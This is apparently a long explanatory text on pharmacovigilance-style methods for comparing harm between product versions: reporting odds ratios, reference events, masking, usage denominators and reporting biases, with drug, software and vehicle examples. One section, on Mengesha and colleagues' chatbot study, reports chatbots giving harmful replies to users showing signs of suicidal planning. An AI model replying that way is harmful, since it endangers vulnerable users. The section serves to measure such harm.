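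The simplest choice of reference events is all other reports on the two versions. This gives the largest counts, but it assumes that the new version changed nothing else that people report, and new versions are usually made to change something. If B fixes many small faults, it will receive fewer other reports, which will make its harm look worse. Selected events, such as the sign-in freezes, give smaller counts but allow a more specific argument about why the version could not have affected them.

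A good reference event should be noticed in the same way as the harm and reach the database by the same route. If doctors report the injuries and customers report the frozen screens, a campaign that urged only the doctors using B to report would raise the ROR. The reference event should also not be a consequence of the harm. Analysts usually count a report that mentions both as a case of harm and leave it out of the reference group. Choosing the reference events before looking at the harm counts keeps analysts from picking events because they give the answer they want.

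The analyst can partly test the choice of reference event by trying a second one. Suppose users also report being charged twice, 20 times for A and 120 times for B. The ratio is 6, the same as for frozen screens (50 and 300 reports). If B had only 60 reports of double charges, the ROR would be 2.42 with frozen screens as the reference and 4.84 with double charges, and at least one of the two events would be a poor stand-in. Agreement does not prove that both are sound, because a surge in harm reports alone would leave both reference counts unchanged. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of test to the statistical method. There is no accepted standard method, and results vary substantially between methods, so the paper proposes that a finding is more robust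 if it varies less between them.

The choice of reference event also affects what the ROR estimates. Frozen screens are equally common in low-risk and high-risk use, so they track the number of sessions, and the ROR estimates the ratio of harm per session as people actually use the versions. If the reference event were instead ten times as common in high-risk use, as the harm is, B's riskier case mix would raise both kinds of report by a factor of 2.42. The ROR would then be 1, the correct ratio for the same kind of use. An analyst seldom knows that two events respond to risk so similarly, but a reference event that arises in the same tasks as the harm will usually remove some of the effect of case mix, while one that arises at sign-in removes none.

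### Induced exposure in road safety

Road safety researchers have the same problem when they study a vehicle feature, because police crash records rarely show how many miles cars with and without the feature have driven. In a method called induced exposure, they infer the amount of driving from crashes that the feature cannot affect.

Electronic stability control, for instance, brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, which can prevent crashes in which the driver loses control. It does not affect whether a car waiting at a red light is hit from behind, so the number of cars in each group that are hit this way can stand in for the time that group spends in traffic.

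Take some invented figures for one car model, sold both with and without the feature:

| | Loss-of-control crashes | Struck from behind while stationary |
|---|---|---|
| With stability control | 150 | 500 |
| Without stability control | 400 | 1,000 |

The odds ratio is (150 ÷ 500) ÷ (400 ÷ 1,000) = 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.93. If the assumptions hold, the feature reduced loss-of-control crashes by a quarter for the same amount of driving. This is the same calculation as the ROR, with struck cars in place of frozen screens.

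This example also shows how a reference event can measure the wrong kind of use. Drivers usually get hit from behind in dense traffic, while skids are more likely on fast, wet or icy roads. If buyers in cities were more likely to choose stability control, their cars would have many reference crashes and few skids, and the feature would seem more effective than it is. Restricting both columns to crashes on the same type of road would help. Comparing cars of the same model, as here, also avoids crediting stability control with the effects of better tyres or a lower centre of gravity on newer models.

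### Masking by other reports

A large number of reports about something else can hide a harm. This is called masking. Suppose B has a new, harmless fault, a flickering icon, and 300 people report it. If the reference group is all other reports, B now has 600 of them. The ROR falls from 2.42 to 1.21, which makes B look much safer. Excluding reports of flickering icons from the reference group for both versions brings the ROR back to 2.42.

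In drug databases, masking often comes from a different product. Fusaroli and colleagues show this with venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis and appear in 43% of the reports of it in the World Health Organization's global database. These reports make the reaction look common across all drugs, which raises the number expected for venlafaxine. By the end of 2003, venlafaxine had 15 rhabdomyolysis reports, against 23 expected. After they removed the rhabdomyolysis reports that involved statins, it had 14, against 6 expected. Removing those reports could have made the excess visible in 2003 instead of 2010.

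Maignen, Hauben and Dogné use a masking ratio to calculate how strongly one product hides a signal for another. A table that contains only versions A and B excludes other products, so it avoids the kind of masking that affected venlafaxine. Either version's own reports can still mask a signal, as in the flickering icon example. Conversely, if A had many reports of a trivial fault that B fixed, A's reference group would be too large and B would look more harmful than it is.

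### Two drug comparisons from 2026

*Comparative Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Selected Cardiotoxicity Signals Associated with Doxorubicin and Epirubicin* (Fiat, Butuca and colleagues, 2026) calculated direct RORs between two closely related cancer drugs. It used healthcare professionals' reports from EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, with all other events as the reference. Most of the database's reports on both drugs came from outside the European Economic Area. Doxorubicin's ROR against epirubicin was 3.98 (interval 2.32 to 6.84) for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, and 1.49 (1.31 to 1.69) for cardiac failure. Including reports from patients and others hardly changed the results.

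The paper also gives the number of reports in each broad group of disorders, from all types of reporter. The table below uses these numbers to show how much the choice of reference group matters. It compares reports of heart disorders (4,459 for doxorubicin and 1,406 for epirubicin) with several possible reference groups. The ratios are approximate because a report that lists two disorders can appear in two groups.

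| Reference group | Doxorubicin reports | Epirubicin reports | Ratio for heart disorders, doxorubicin to epirubicin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other reports | 47,798 | 29,643 | 1.97 |
| Blood disorders | 17,273 | 16,050 | 2.95 |
| Digestive disorders | 6,345 | 4,292 | 2.15 |
| Skin disorders | 4,183 | 1,306 | 0.99 |
| Infections | 9,334 | 1,073 | 0.36 |

Doxorubicin's rate of heart disorders appears to be about three times epirubicin's or about a third of it, depending on the reference group. None of these groups is a good choice, since either drug may cause the disorders in it. Using all other reports as the reference avoids choosing one group, but it averages over groups that give different results.

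The patients also differed. Women accounted for 85.5% of the epirubicin reports and 55.1% of the doxorubicin reports, which fits epirubicin's main use in breast cancer. The data lacked full information on cumulative dose, which strongly affects the risk of heart damage. Fiat and colleagues note that clinical trials also found epirubicin less toxic to the heart, so the direction of their result is plausible. The trials are better evidence for it, and the researchers say their own results should not determine which drug a patient receives.

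In *QT-related adverse events with ondansetron and olanzapine*, Gandhi, Parhizgar and Bhise (2026) took a more cautious approach to comparing two drugs that doctors give for nausea. They looked for reports of QT prolongation, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery, and of the dangerous heart rhythm it can lead to. They calculated each drug's ROR against the whole FDA database and got 27.24 for ondansetron and 8.70 for olanzapine. They chose not to test formally whether one drug's ratio was higher than the other's, but still concluded that ondansetron had the stronger signal.

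Readers can compare the two drugs directly from the report counts, even though the drugs are in separate tables. QT problems appear in 128 of 2,608 ondansetron reports and 245 of 15,257 olanzapine reports, which gives a direct ROR of 3.16. The interval is 2.54 to 3.93, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing 27.24 by 8.70 gives almost the same ratio, 3.13.

The comparison is much weaker on the reporting condition. Hospital staff often inject ondansetron into patients whose heart rhythm they are already monitoring, so they are likely to notice a problem and connect it with the drug. Most olanzapine reports concern long-term psychiatric treatment, where a similar problem may go unnoticed. The results also depended on which drug the reporter considered the main suspect. When the team included reports that listed the drug as a secondary suspect, ondansetron's ROR fell to 21.46 and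 olanzapine's rose to 9.37, so the ratio between them dropped from 3.13 to 2.29. The team had good reasons to refuse a formal test, but these are also reasons not to call one signal stronger if readers will take that to mean a greater risk.

### Checking RORs against trials

Researchers can use randomised trials to test how well RORs track real differences in risk, because chance decides who receives the drug and both groups are checked for harm. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Risk Measures*, Beau-Lejdstrom, Crook and colleagues (2019) started with 150 drugs chosen at random from the FDA's database. They then searched Cochrane reviews, which pool trial results, for odds ratios for the same drugs and reactions. They found matches for only 6 drugs, covering 125 reactions.

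The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of ratios was 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squared, this means the RORs accounted for about 4% of the variation in the trial results. For one drug, the lung medicine roflumilast, the correlation was 0.78, or about 61% of the variation. Roflumilast reached the market in 2011, more recently than most, and reports on a new drug may be less shaped by what doctors already expect. One drug out of six is too few to establish that, especially one singled out after the results were known.

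Cutroneo and colleagues discuss several other comparisons, some of which used observational studies instead of trials. They describe the correlations as moderate to weak and limited to reactions that doctors can verify objectively, that follow from the drug's known action, and that are not part of the illness being treated. In their view, the size of an ROR may help set priorities when no better study exists, but it can't replace a relative risk.

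The two ratios disagree partly because an ROR from routine screening compares a drug with all other drugs in the database, while a trial compares it with a placebo or a particular alternative. A direct ROR between two versions has a better-matched comparator, so these correlations may understate how well it would do. But even a high correlation would not have shown that the RORs were the right size. If every ROR were three times the true ratio, the correlation between the logarithms of the RORs and the true ratios would still be 1.

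## Estimating how much each version was used

The ROR needs a reference event that the new version didn't affect. An analyst who can count or estimate use can do without one and divide each version's reports by its use, which in the running example gives:

**reporting rate ratio = (276 ÷ 3,000,000) ÷ (19 ÷ 1,000,000) = 4.84**

Adjusting for B having three times A's use lowers the ratio from 14.5 to 4.84. This remaining ratio is the product of a factor of 2.42 from case mix and a factor of 2 from reporting, so B still looks nearly five times as harmful as A, even though the two are equally dangerous in every kind of use. The 95% interval, 3.0 to 7.7, covers only chance variation in the 19 and 276 reports and treats the session counts as exact.

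Analysts outside the company that runs a product rarely have exact session counts, so they usually have to use a substitute that rises and falls with use. The substitute can be far too low or too high without affecting the comparison, as long as it is wrong by the same proportion for both versions. Suppose an analyst can count sessions only for users who agreed to share their data. If these users account for 20% of each version's sessions, the counts are 200,000 for A and 600,000 for B, and the ratio is still 4.84. If they account for 20% of A's sessions but 10% of B's, the counts are 200,000 and 300,000, and the ratio doubles to 9.7.

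### The common substitutes

| Substitute | What it counts | Errors that can differ between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | Copies or devices that left the maker or the shop | Unsold stock, returns, units no longer in use |
| Doses distributed | Doses sent to clinics and pharmacies | Doses that expired or that nobody took |
| Prescriptions | Prescriptions written or dispensed | Different lengths of treatment, patients who stop early |
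| Registries | Patients or devices that somebody enrolled | Hospitals that don't take part, patients who drop out |
| Active installations | Copies that recently sent a signal | Users who refuse to share data, heavy and light use counted alike |
| Surveys | People who say they use the product | Faulty memory, users who don't know their version |
| Web traffic | Visits to a website | Use through apps or other software, visits with no relevant use |
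| Published user counts | Accounts active in a week or a month | Several versions in one total, people with several accounts |

Active installations come closer to use than sales do, but they can still include a lot of idle software. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues, 2011) used figures from Debian, a free operating system whose users can choose to report which software packages they have installed. Debian separates packages that people used in the past 30 days from those that are merely present. If most copies of an old version are unused, dividing its reports by all installations will make it look safer than it is.

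The correlation between a package's popularity and its number of defect reports was 0.45. Packages with few users always had few reports, while popular packages could have few or many. A short list of reports is therefore weak evidence about a version that hardly anyone has used. At A's reporting rate of 19 per million sessions, a new version with 10,000 sessions would have 0.19 expected reports and an 83% chance of having none.

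Customer counts measure use less directly than installation counts do. Santoro gives hiring software as an example. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use systems that track job applicants, but nobody outside those companies knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. For hospitals, he suggests counting the decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation. That would require patient records to flag such decisions, and most do not.

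Adding up several companies' users also overstates the total, because it counts anyone who uses two services twice. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey of US adults who had used chatbots for health information, in which about 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Google's Gemini. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the group had used both.

### Reports per prescription: the case of cerivastatin

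Bayer withdrew its statin cerivastatin from the US market in August 2001 after reports of rhabdomyolysis, the muscle breakdown in the venlafaxine example. From October 1997 to December 2000, the FDA received 772 reports of it in people taking statins, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. Of these, 387 concerned cerivastatin and 187 concerned simvastatin, the statin with the next highest number. Going by counts alone, rhabdomyolysis would seem about twice as common with cerivastatin as with simvastatin.

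In 2002 Judy Staffa and colleagues at the FDA compared statins by dividing reported deaths by prescriptions. The rate for all statins was about 0.15 reported deaths per million prescriptions. Cerivastatin had 31 reported deaths in the United States and, according to Science News' *Dangerous Practices*, nearly 10 million prescriptions. That is slightly more than 3 reported deaths per million, or about 20 times the rate for all statins. Because the rate for all statins includes cerivastatin, the gap between cerivastatin and the other statins was even wider.

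Prescriptions are an imperfect measure of exposure, since one may cover a month of treatment and another three months. But such differences could hardly produce a twentyfold gap. Prescription counts can't rule out that harm from cerivastatin was much more likely to be reported, which could have contributed to the gap.

A later study, *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs*, measured the harm rate from insurance claims instead of voluntary reports. It followed 252,460 patients in 11 US health plans, 24 of whom went to hospital with rhabdomyolysis during treatment. Among patients who took a statin without a fibrate (another type of drug for blood fats), the rate was 5.34 cases per 10,000 person-years for cerivastatin and 0.44 for three other statins combined, a ratio of about 12. This ratio is for hospital cases, not deaths, so it needn't match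 the ratio from the reports, but it confirms that cerivastatin was much more dangerous.

The rates were much higher when patients also took a fibrate. According to Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch*, the same study found 1,035 cases per 10,000 person-years for cerivastatin with a fibrate, against 5.98 for the other three statins with one. If 1% of treatment time with every statin included a fibrate, cerivastatin's overall rate would be 15.6, almost three times its rate without fibrates, while the others' would rise only from 0.44 to 0.50. The rate ratio would rise from 12 to about 32. A count of statin prescriptions doesn't show how many patients were taking both drugs. Ardati, Stolley and colleagues, at the campaign group Public Citizen, found that fibrates were more common in cerivastatin cases than in cases involving other statins.

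### Sales run ahead of use

A manufacturer may count a device as sold when it leaves the factory, months before a hospital connects it to a patient. This delay makes little difference for an established version, because about as many devices enter stockrooms as leave them. Stocks of a new version are still building up, so a larger share of the devices sold have not yet been used. Those in use have also had less time to fail.

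Suppose an old pump has 120,000 units in use throughout a year. The manufacturer ships 10,000 units of its successor at the start of each month, and each unit goes into use two months later. Both pumps harm one patient per 10,000 months of use.

| | Old pump | New pump |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold by the end of the year | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Months of use during the year | 1,440,000 | 550,000 |
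| Harms | 144 | 55 |
| Harms per 1,000 units sold | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| Harms per 10,000 months of use | 1 | 1 |

Dividing reports of harm by sales makes the new pump look less than half as dangerous as the old one. Dividing by months of use removes this error, provided that the risk stays the same throughout a pump's life. If the battery tends to fail in the third year, the new pump will look safer than it is, because none of its units are that old yet, however many months of use they have accumulated in total. If most harm comes from mistakes during setup, the new pump will look more dangerous than it is, because a larger share of its months of use falls in that early period.

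*Measurement of failure rate in widely distributed software* estimated the average time between failures for two successive releases of a commercial program with hundreds of thousands of customers. The average was around four years for one release and two years for the next, so a copy of the second release failed about twice as often.

### Counting failures within a fixed period

One way to allow for a version's age is to count failures over the same length of time for every installation. Mockus and Weiss (2008), in *Interval Quality*, proposed measuring the probability that a customer will see a failure within a set interval after a software release. In an interview published by InformIT, the software engineer Watts Humphrey recalled helping to design an earlier measure that counted the defects found in a product's first six months of installation.

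The telecommunications company Avaya adopted a version of the measure, which Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues (2014), in *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems*, define as follows:

**fixed-period failure rate = systems with a confirmed defect within n months of installation ÷ all systems installed in the first m months after release**

A system is one installation at a customer's site. Avaya usually sets m at 7 and n at 1, 3 or 6. Suppose customers install 5,000 systems with an old release and 1,000 with a new one during each release's first seven months, and 90 of the old systems and 24 of the new ones have a confirmed defect within three months of installation. The old release has almost four times as many affected systems, but the new release's failure rate is 1.33 times as high (2.4% compared with 1.8%). Avaya's standard for the three-month rate was 2%.

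Both time limits are necessary. The limit on n gives each system the same amount of time to fail. The limit on m prevents a mature release from being compared with a brand-new one, which would favour the mature release because installations tend to go more smoothly once the developers have fixed the early defects. However, the measure takes time to complete and misses slow failures. With m at 7 and n at 3, the last systems reach the end of their three months ten months after the release, and failures that take a year to develop are not counted.

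Hackbarth and colleagues justify the measure with data on 272,000 installations and upgrades of one Avaya product since 2002. The number of defects that customers found rose linearly with the number of systems installed, so the raw count mostly reflected how widely a release was installed. Mockus and Weiss also compared interval quality with defect density, a traditional measure of defects relative to the amount of code. Across six releases of a large telecommunications system, they were surprised to find that customers tended to have a lower chance of seeing a failure in releases with higher defect density.

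The method depends on knowing when each system was installed and which system each complaint concerns. A company with service contracts has those records, but the public MAUDE database doesn't contain the installation dates of devices that never failed. The measure also gives a busy call centre the same weight as a small office, because it adjusts for time installed but not for how heavily each system was used. And it doesn't correct for under-reporting or the effects of screening. Avaya's staff confirmed fewer than 1% of service requests as defects, and if they became stricter between two releases, the second would appear to have improved.

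Even after adjusting for time, a comparison between versions depends on what the analyst measures. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* examined the web browser Firefox, whose developers had moved to a much shorter release cycle. After adjusting for the time between releases, it found a negligible difference in the number of bugs reported after release. But versions from the short cycle typically ran for less time before failing, which the bug reports alone would not have shown.

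### Building a denominator from published figures

Nobody outside the companies has installation records for chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate use from several incomplete sources. Their framework ranks estimates in four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, expert judgment, and abstention. The study of chatbots and self-harm belongs to the second tier. It compares calendar years instead of model versions, but the same steps would apply to two versions if each had its own figures.

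| Input | Value | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | Growth in a straight line between these dates |
| Share of ChatGPT users in the US | About 18% | The same share throughout |
| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots | About 75%, falling to about 60% | Users divide between services as traffic does |
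| Weekly users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | OpenAI's figure from October 2025 holds for every month and every service |
| Undesired replies in such conversations | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | ChatGPT's default models represent all services |

The last row relies on OpenAI's own comparison of its models' replies. For January 2024, multiplying 140 million users by 18% and dividing by 75% gives about 34 million US users of all services. Of these, 0.15%, or 51,000 a week, would have had a relevant conversation, and 60% of those conversations, or about 31,000, would have included a harmful reply. Repeating the calculation for each month gives these totals:

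| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The third ratio is the second divided by the first. The paper reverses this division, printing it as 3 ÷ 1.7, but its answer, 0.55, is close to correct.

Harm per conversation is the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of relevant ones. Both numbers depend on the same estimate of how many conversations took place, so most errors in that estimate cancel. If the true figure were 0.3% of users in both years instead of 0.15%, both numbers would double and the ratio would still be 0.56. The ratio depends almost entirely on the shares of undesired replies. User counts affect it only by giving the later, busier months of 2025 more weight.

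Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. If use grew linearly between the published figures, ChatGPT had about 600 million weekly users in July, which implies roughly 160 million US users across all services and 145,000 harmful conversations a week. By December there were 243 million US users, but only 8% of replies were undesired, so there were about 29,000 harmful conversations a week, slightly below the January 2024 level. On these assumptions, total harm rose steeply and then fell, but comparing the years shows only an increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

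The absolute numbers are much less certain than the ratio. OpenAI measured the share of undesired replies in "challenging" conversations, so applying those shares to every relevant conversation probably overestimates the number of harmful ones. OpenAI had also published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

### From one provider to the whole market

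The boldest assumption is that ChatGPT's figures apply to every other chatbot. The other services' share of the market grew during the study, so any error in this step also grew. One test is to drop the assumption that they improved. Suppose that ChatGPT had 65% of relevant conversations in 2025, and that the other services continued to give undesired replies in 60% of cases:

**harmful share in 2025 = (0.65 × 33%) + (0.35 × 60%) = 43%**

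Harm per conversation would then be 0.71 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56. The decline would be smaller but wouldn't disappear.

The assumption that every service's users have such conversations equally often is weaker. Services that let people talk to invented characters are popular with teenagers, and most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers. Suppose that users of all the other services had relevant conversations ten times as often as ChatGPT users. With 25% of users in 2024 and 35% in 2025, those services' share of relevant conversations would rise from 77% to 84%. If 60% of their conversations remained harmful, harm per conversation would be 0.93 times its former level, and almost all the apparent improvement would disappear.

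A tenfold difference is invented and fairly extreme, but as of May 2026 Google had published no comparable number for Gemini, the second-largest service. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or character services separately. The published data support a claim about ChatGPT better than one about chatbots in general.

### How they treat uncertainty

Mengesha and colleagues give each of their four totals an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. They chose 2 for both harm totals and 1.5 for both totals of relevant conversations, and describe these choices as rough. They then draw random values for the four totals many times and classify each draw. A draw is "mitigating" if use rises while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if both rise. If either changes by less than about 5%, the draw is "unclassifiable".

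The final weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The mitigating weight is lower than the probability that harm per conversation fell, because the method adjusts for disagreement between the draws. With the paper's factors, harm per conversation falls clearly in about 82% of draws and rises clearly in about 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the difference, about 69% using unrounded figures, as classifiable. It divides that 69% between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions, about 6 to 1, and adds the rest to unclassifiable. With the same factors but no adjustment, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.56 runs from about 0.18 to 1.7.

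That interval treats the errors in harm and use as independent, though both totals contain the same estimate of conversations. An error in that estimate would cancel in reality, but it adds uncertainty in the simulation. The factors also don't allow for the possibility that other services behaved quite differently from ChatGPT, unless the analyst deliberately widens them.

Assuming independence suits the running example better, because the reports and the session counts come from separate sources. If each version's session count has an uncertainty factor of 1.5, the interval around the reporting rate ratio of 4.84 widens from 3.0–7.7 to 2.3–10.1. The wider interval still accounts only for chance in the reports and error in the estimated amount of use.

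A second case in the paper, on self-driving cars, also uses separate sources. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. By the paper's estimates, the cars drove 57 million and 187 million miles in those years, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. Even for these cars, which Santoro treats as the exception, the public mileage figure for 2025 had to be estimated indirectly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven 170 million miles in total by the end of that year, and divided this by its share of all self-driving miles. For that share, they averaged 49%, from an industry report on miles, and 68%, which was Waymo's share of crash reports.

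A share of crashes is a poor substitute for a share of miles because it assumes Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using only the 49% gives about 234 million miles for 2025 and 4.4 crashes per million miles, while using only the 68% gives about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. Either way, the rate fell from 2024, but the drop could be about half or only a fifth. The paper's simulation gave "mitigating" a 91% weight in this case.

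### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues abstain if the plausible range for a total spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts can't agree on a range. Their software for counting harms in incident databases is stricter and reports no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. In the chatbot study, the AI Incident Database had only two full matches for 2024, so the software would not have reported a trend from it. The chatbot result comes from the published usage figures instead.

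They did abstain from estimating how many wrongful arrests facial recognition had caused. Press coverage and lawsuits had revealed only a few cases a year, while seven federal agencies together had made about 60,000 searches over several years. Nobody had compiled the searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Little evidence connected the known cases to the number of searches, so the true number of wrongful arrests could be almost anywhere between the two.

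They also abstained on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial companies. In the data they used, confirmed breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Many records in the sector gave no company size, and different organisations contributed data each year, so the fall may not have been real. The amount of use was even harder to estimate, because exposure here is the number of attempted attacks, and neither the attackers nor their targets report most failed attempts.

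## Differences in how readily harm is reported

The reporting rate ratio of 4.84 between versions B and A still includes a factor of 2 that comes from reporting rather than harm. Better session counts would not reveal this factor, because nobody counts the harms that go unreported. An analyst has to work out what could have made people report harm from one version more readily, and whether it would also have raised their reports of everything else. The ROR removes an influence that raised all reports, but not one that raised only reports of the harm in question.

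### The first years after launch

Doctors may watch a new drug more closely than one they have prescribed for years. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how British reports on a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years after a drug's approval and then fell. Drug safety specialists call this the Weber effect. If it held generally, a two-year-old version would look worse than its five-year-old predecessor even if both did the same harm.

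Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration*, looked for the pattern in 334,984 US reports on 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. For most drugs, reports rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline in the third and fourth years, only six showed one. The researchers note that in Weber's day, British doctors had guidelines to pay special attention to a drug for its first two years, which may have produced the peak.

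The team had no usage data and counted only reports. If a drug's use doubles while its harm rate and its reports stay level, each harm has become half as likely to reach the database, and a plain count would miss that change. They cite an FDA study that accounted for use and also found no Weber pattern. The pattern does sometimes appear, though. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it in EU reports on only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, so no standard correction for novelty would suit all three.

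An early peak may also reflect real harm. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures for reducing the incidence of adverse drug reactions* examined the arthritis drug iguratimod in Japan, using a scheme that followed every patient who received it. Adverse reactions were most frequent just after launch and fell significantly once the company introduced safety measures. An analyst who put that peak down to the Weber effect would have removed a real difference. (Closer attention could have raised the early count even here, since somebody still has to notice each reaction.)

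Weber wrote that the decline came from mild reactions, while doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. Counting only serious harms for both versions should therefore reduce a novelty effect, but the counts will be smaller.

### Warnings, news and lawsuits

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or lawsuits rather than by more harm. After an alert about cerivastatin, the statin that Bayer withdrew in 2001, FDA researchers saw a large increase in reports linking statins to rhabdomyolysis. Cutroneo and colleagues call the spread of reporting from one drug to related drugs a "ripple effect". Publicity about an old version of a product can likewise increase reports about its successor.

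*Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined how common this is among 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. It compared the number of reports before and after each alert and, where the records went back far enough, did the same for a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters earlier. Over two quarters, reports rose by at least 50% after 7 of 43 real alerts and 7 of 43 sham ones. Reports of the specific events named in the alerts rose that much after 10 of 61 real alerts and 14 of 61 sham ones. The paper concluded that alerts clearly stimulate reporting for a few drugs but have little effect on most.

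However, the sham dates are not a neutral comparison. In the one-year analysis, reports of the named event fell by a median of 4.8% after real alerts and rose by 59.3% after sham ones. The year after a sham alert is the year just before the real one, and a rise in reports during that year may have led the FDA to issue the real alert. A warning can also reduce prescriptions, so the number of reports could stay level even if people became more likely to report each harm.

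The paper also lists earlier studies, mostly of a single drug or class, that did find stimulated reporting. In one, reports of key side effects of statins rose after FDA warnings, but reports on statins in general did not. Another found that Australian RORs rose after the media linked a sleeping drug to amnesia and abnormal behaviour during sleep. In both cases the publicity concerned particular harms, so its effect on reporting would not cancel out of an ROR.

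Lawsuits can have a similar effect. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) presents two officials' view that reports associated with litigation can affect the detection of safety problems. Lawyers submitted a substantial share of the reports in *Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia*, a study of drugs that may cause involuntary muscle contractions. According to the paper, this may have inflated some drugs' RORs. Lawsuits take time to organise, so they are more likely to add reports on the older version. An analyst can repeat the comparison without the lawyers' reports, but the data will still include reports that patients submitted themselves after seeing a law firm's advertisement.

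### Easier reporting and late reports

Sometimes reporting becomes easier. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues mention that a 2008 US law has required advertisements for prescription drugs to invite patients to report side effects to the FDA. A heavily advertised new version therefore carries this invitation, which its predecessor may lack. In Japan, company representatives visit clinicians every two to four weeks during the first six months after launch, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, also list patient support programmes as an influence on reporting. Staff who telephone patients about their treatment will hear of problems that the patients would never have reported themselves.

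A change in reporting rules can have the same result. German reports on drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children and adolescents increased between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this to new EU rules that made companies forward non-serious reports too. Similar analyses had found that most of the extra reports came from consumers or described non-serious reactions. If version B came out after such a change, and the harm is serious while the reference event is trivial, the new rules would increase B's reference reports but barely change its harm reports, so the ROR would be too low.

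Reporting delays make the newest version's count too low. Suppose 40% of reports arrive in the same month as the harm, 30% a month later, 20% two months later and 10% three months later. A new version came out three months ago, and each month's harms will eventually lead to 100 reports. So far, 90 reports have arrived for the first month, 70 for the second and 40 for the third, which makes 200 out of 300. If all the old version's reports have arrived, a comparison of the two will understate the new version's rate by a third.

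Dividing each month's count by the share that should have arrived (90%, 70% and 40%) gives 100 for every month. Unlike a fixed cut-off such as 90 days, this correction lets the analyst use the most recent harms. But it assumes that people still report as promptly as before. If news about the product led people to send 60% of their reports in the first month, the latest month would have 60 reports, and the correction would raise that to 150. An analyst can check for this by comparing how quickly reports arrived in different periods. The Japanese study did so by comparing the share that reached the manufacturer within two weeks in the first six months after launch with the share in the next six.

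### The new thyroxine tablets in New Zealand

People may distrust a replacement they did not ask for. About 70,000 New Zealanders take thyroxine, a hormone that an underactive thyroid does not make enough of. Eltroxin, made by GlaxoSmithKline, had been the only government-funded brand since 1973. In 2007 the company moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the inactive ingredients (*Thyroxine*, 2010). The new tablets had the same active ingredient but differed in size, colour, markings and, according to some reports, taste.

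The prescribing advice service bpac published the number of reports that New Zealand's monitoring centre had received by 4 August 2008:

| Period | Reports | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| All years before October 2007 (old tablets) | 14 | Far below 1 |
| 8 October 2007 to mid-June 2008 (new tablets) | 43 | About 1 |
| Mid-June to 4 August 2008 (new tablets) | 419 | About 60 |

The media took up patients' complaints in mid-June. The number of people taking the tablets and the harm from each tablet are both unlikely to have risen about fiftyfold that month, so most of the jump in reports must have come from people becoming more likely to report harm. Some of it was probably a backlog, as people who had felt unwell for months learned that their symptoms were worth reporting and where to report them.

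Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2010), in *Thyroxine*, describe rumours that thyroxine tablets came from India and contained genetically modified ingredients and monosodium glutamate. They argue that a pharmacist who took up the patients' cause probably added to the alarm, because the public regards pharmacists as experts. *Adverse Events Following a Medication Change* reports that extensive testing found only the stated binding agents and the correct dose of thyroxine.

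Those tests do not show whether every patient was as well off on the new tablets. Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, warned in 2008 that small changes in dose can alter hormone levels. It noted that some patients in the reports had raised levels of thyroid-stimulating hormone, a sign that the body is getting too little thyroxine. One can't tell whether the change of tablets caused this without knowing how many patients on the old tablets had raised levels. According to another Medsafe statement, most reports included no blood test results.

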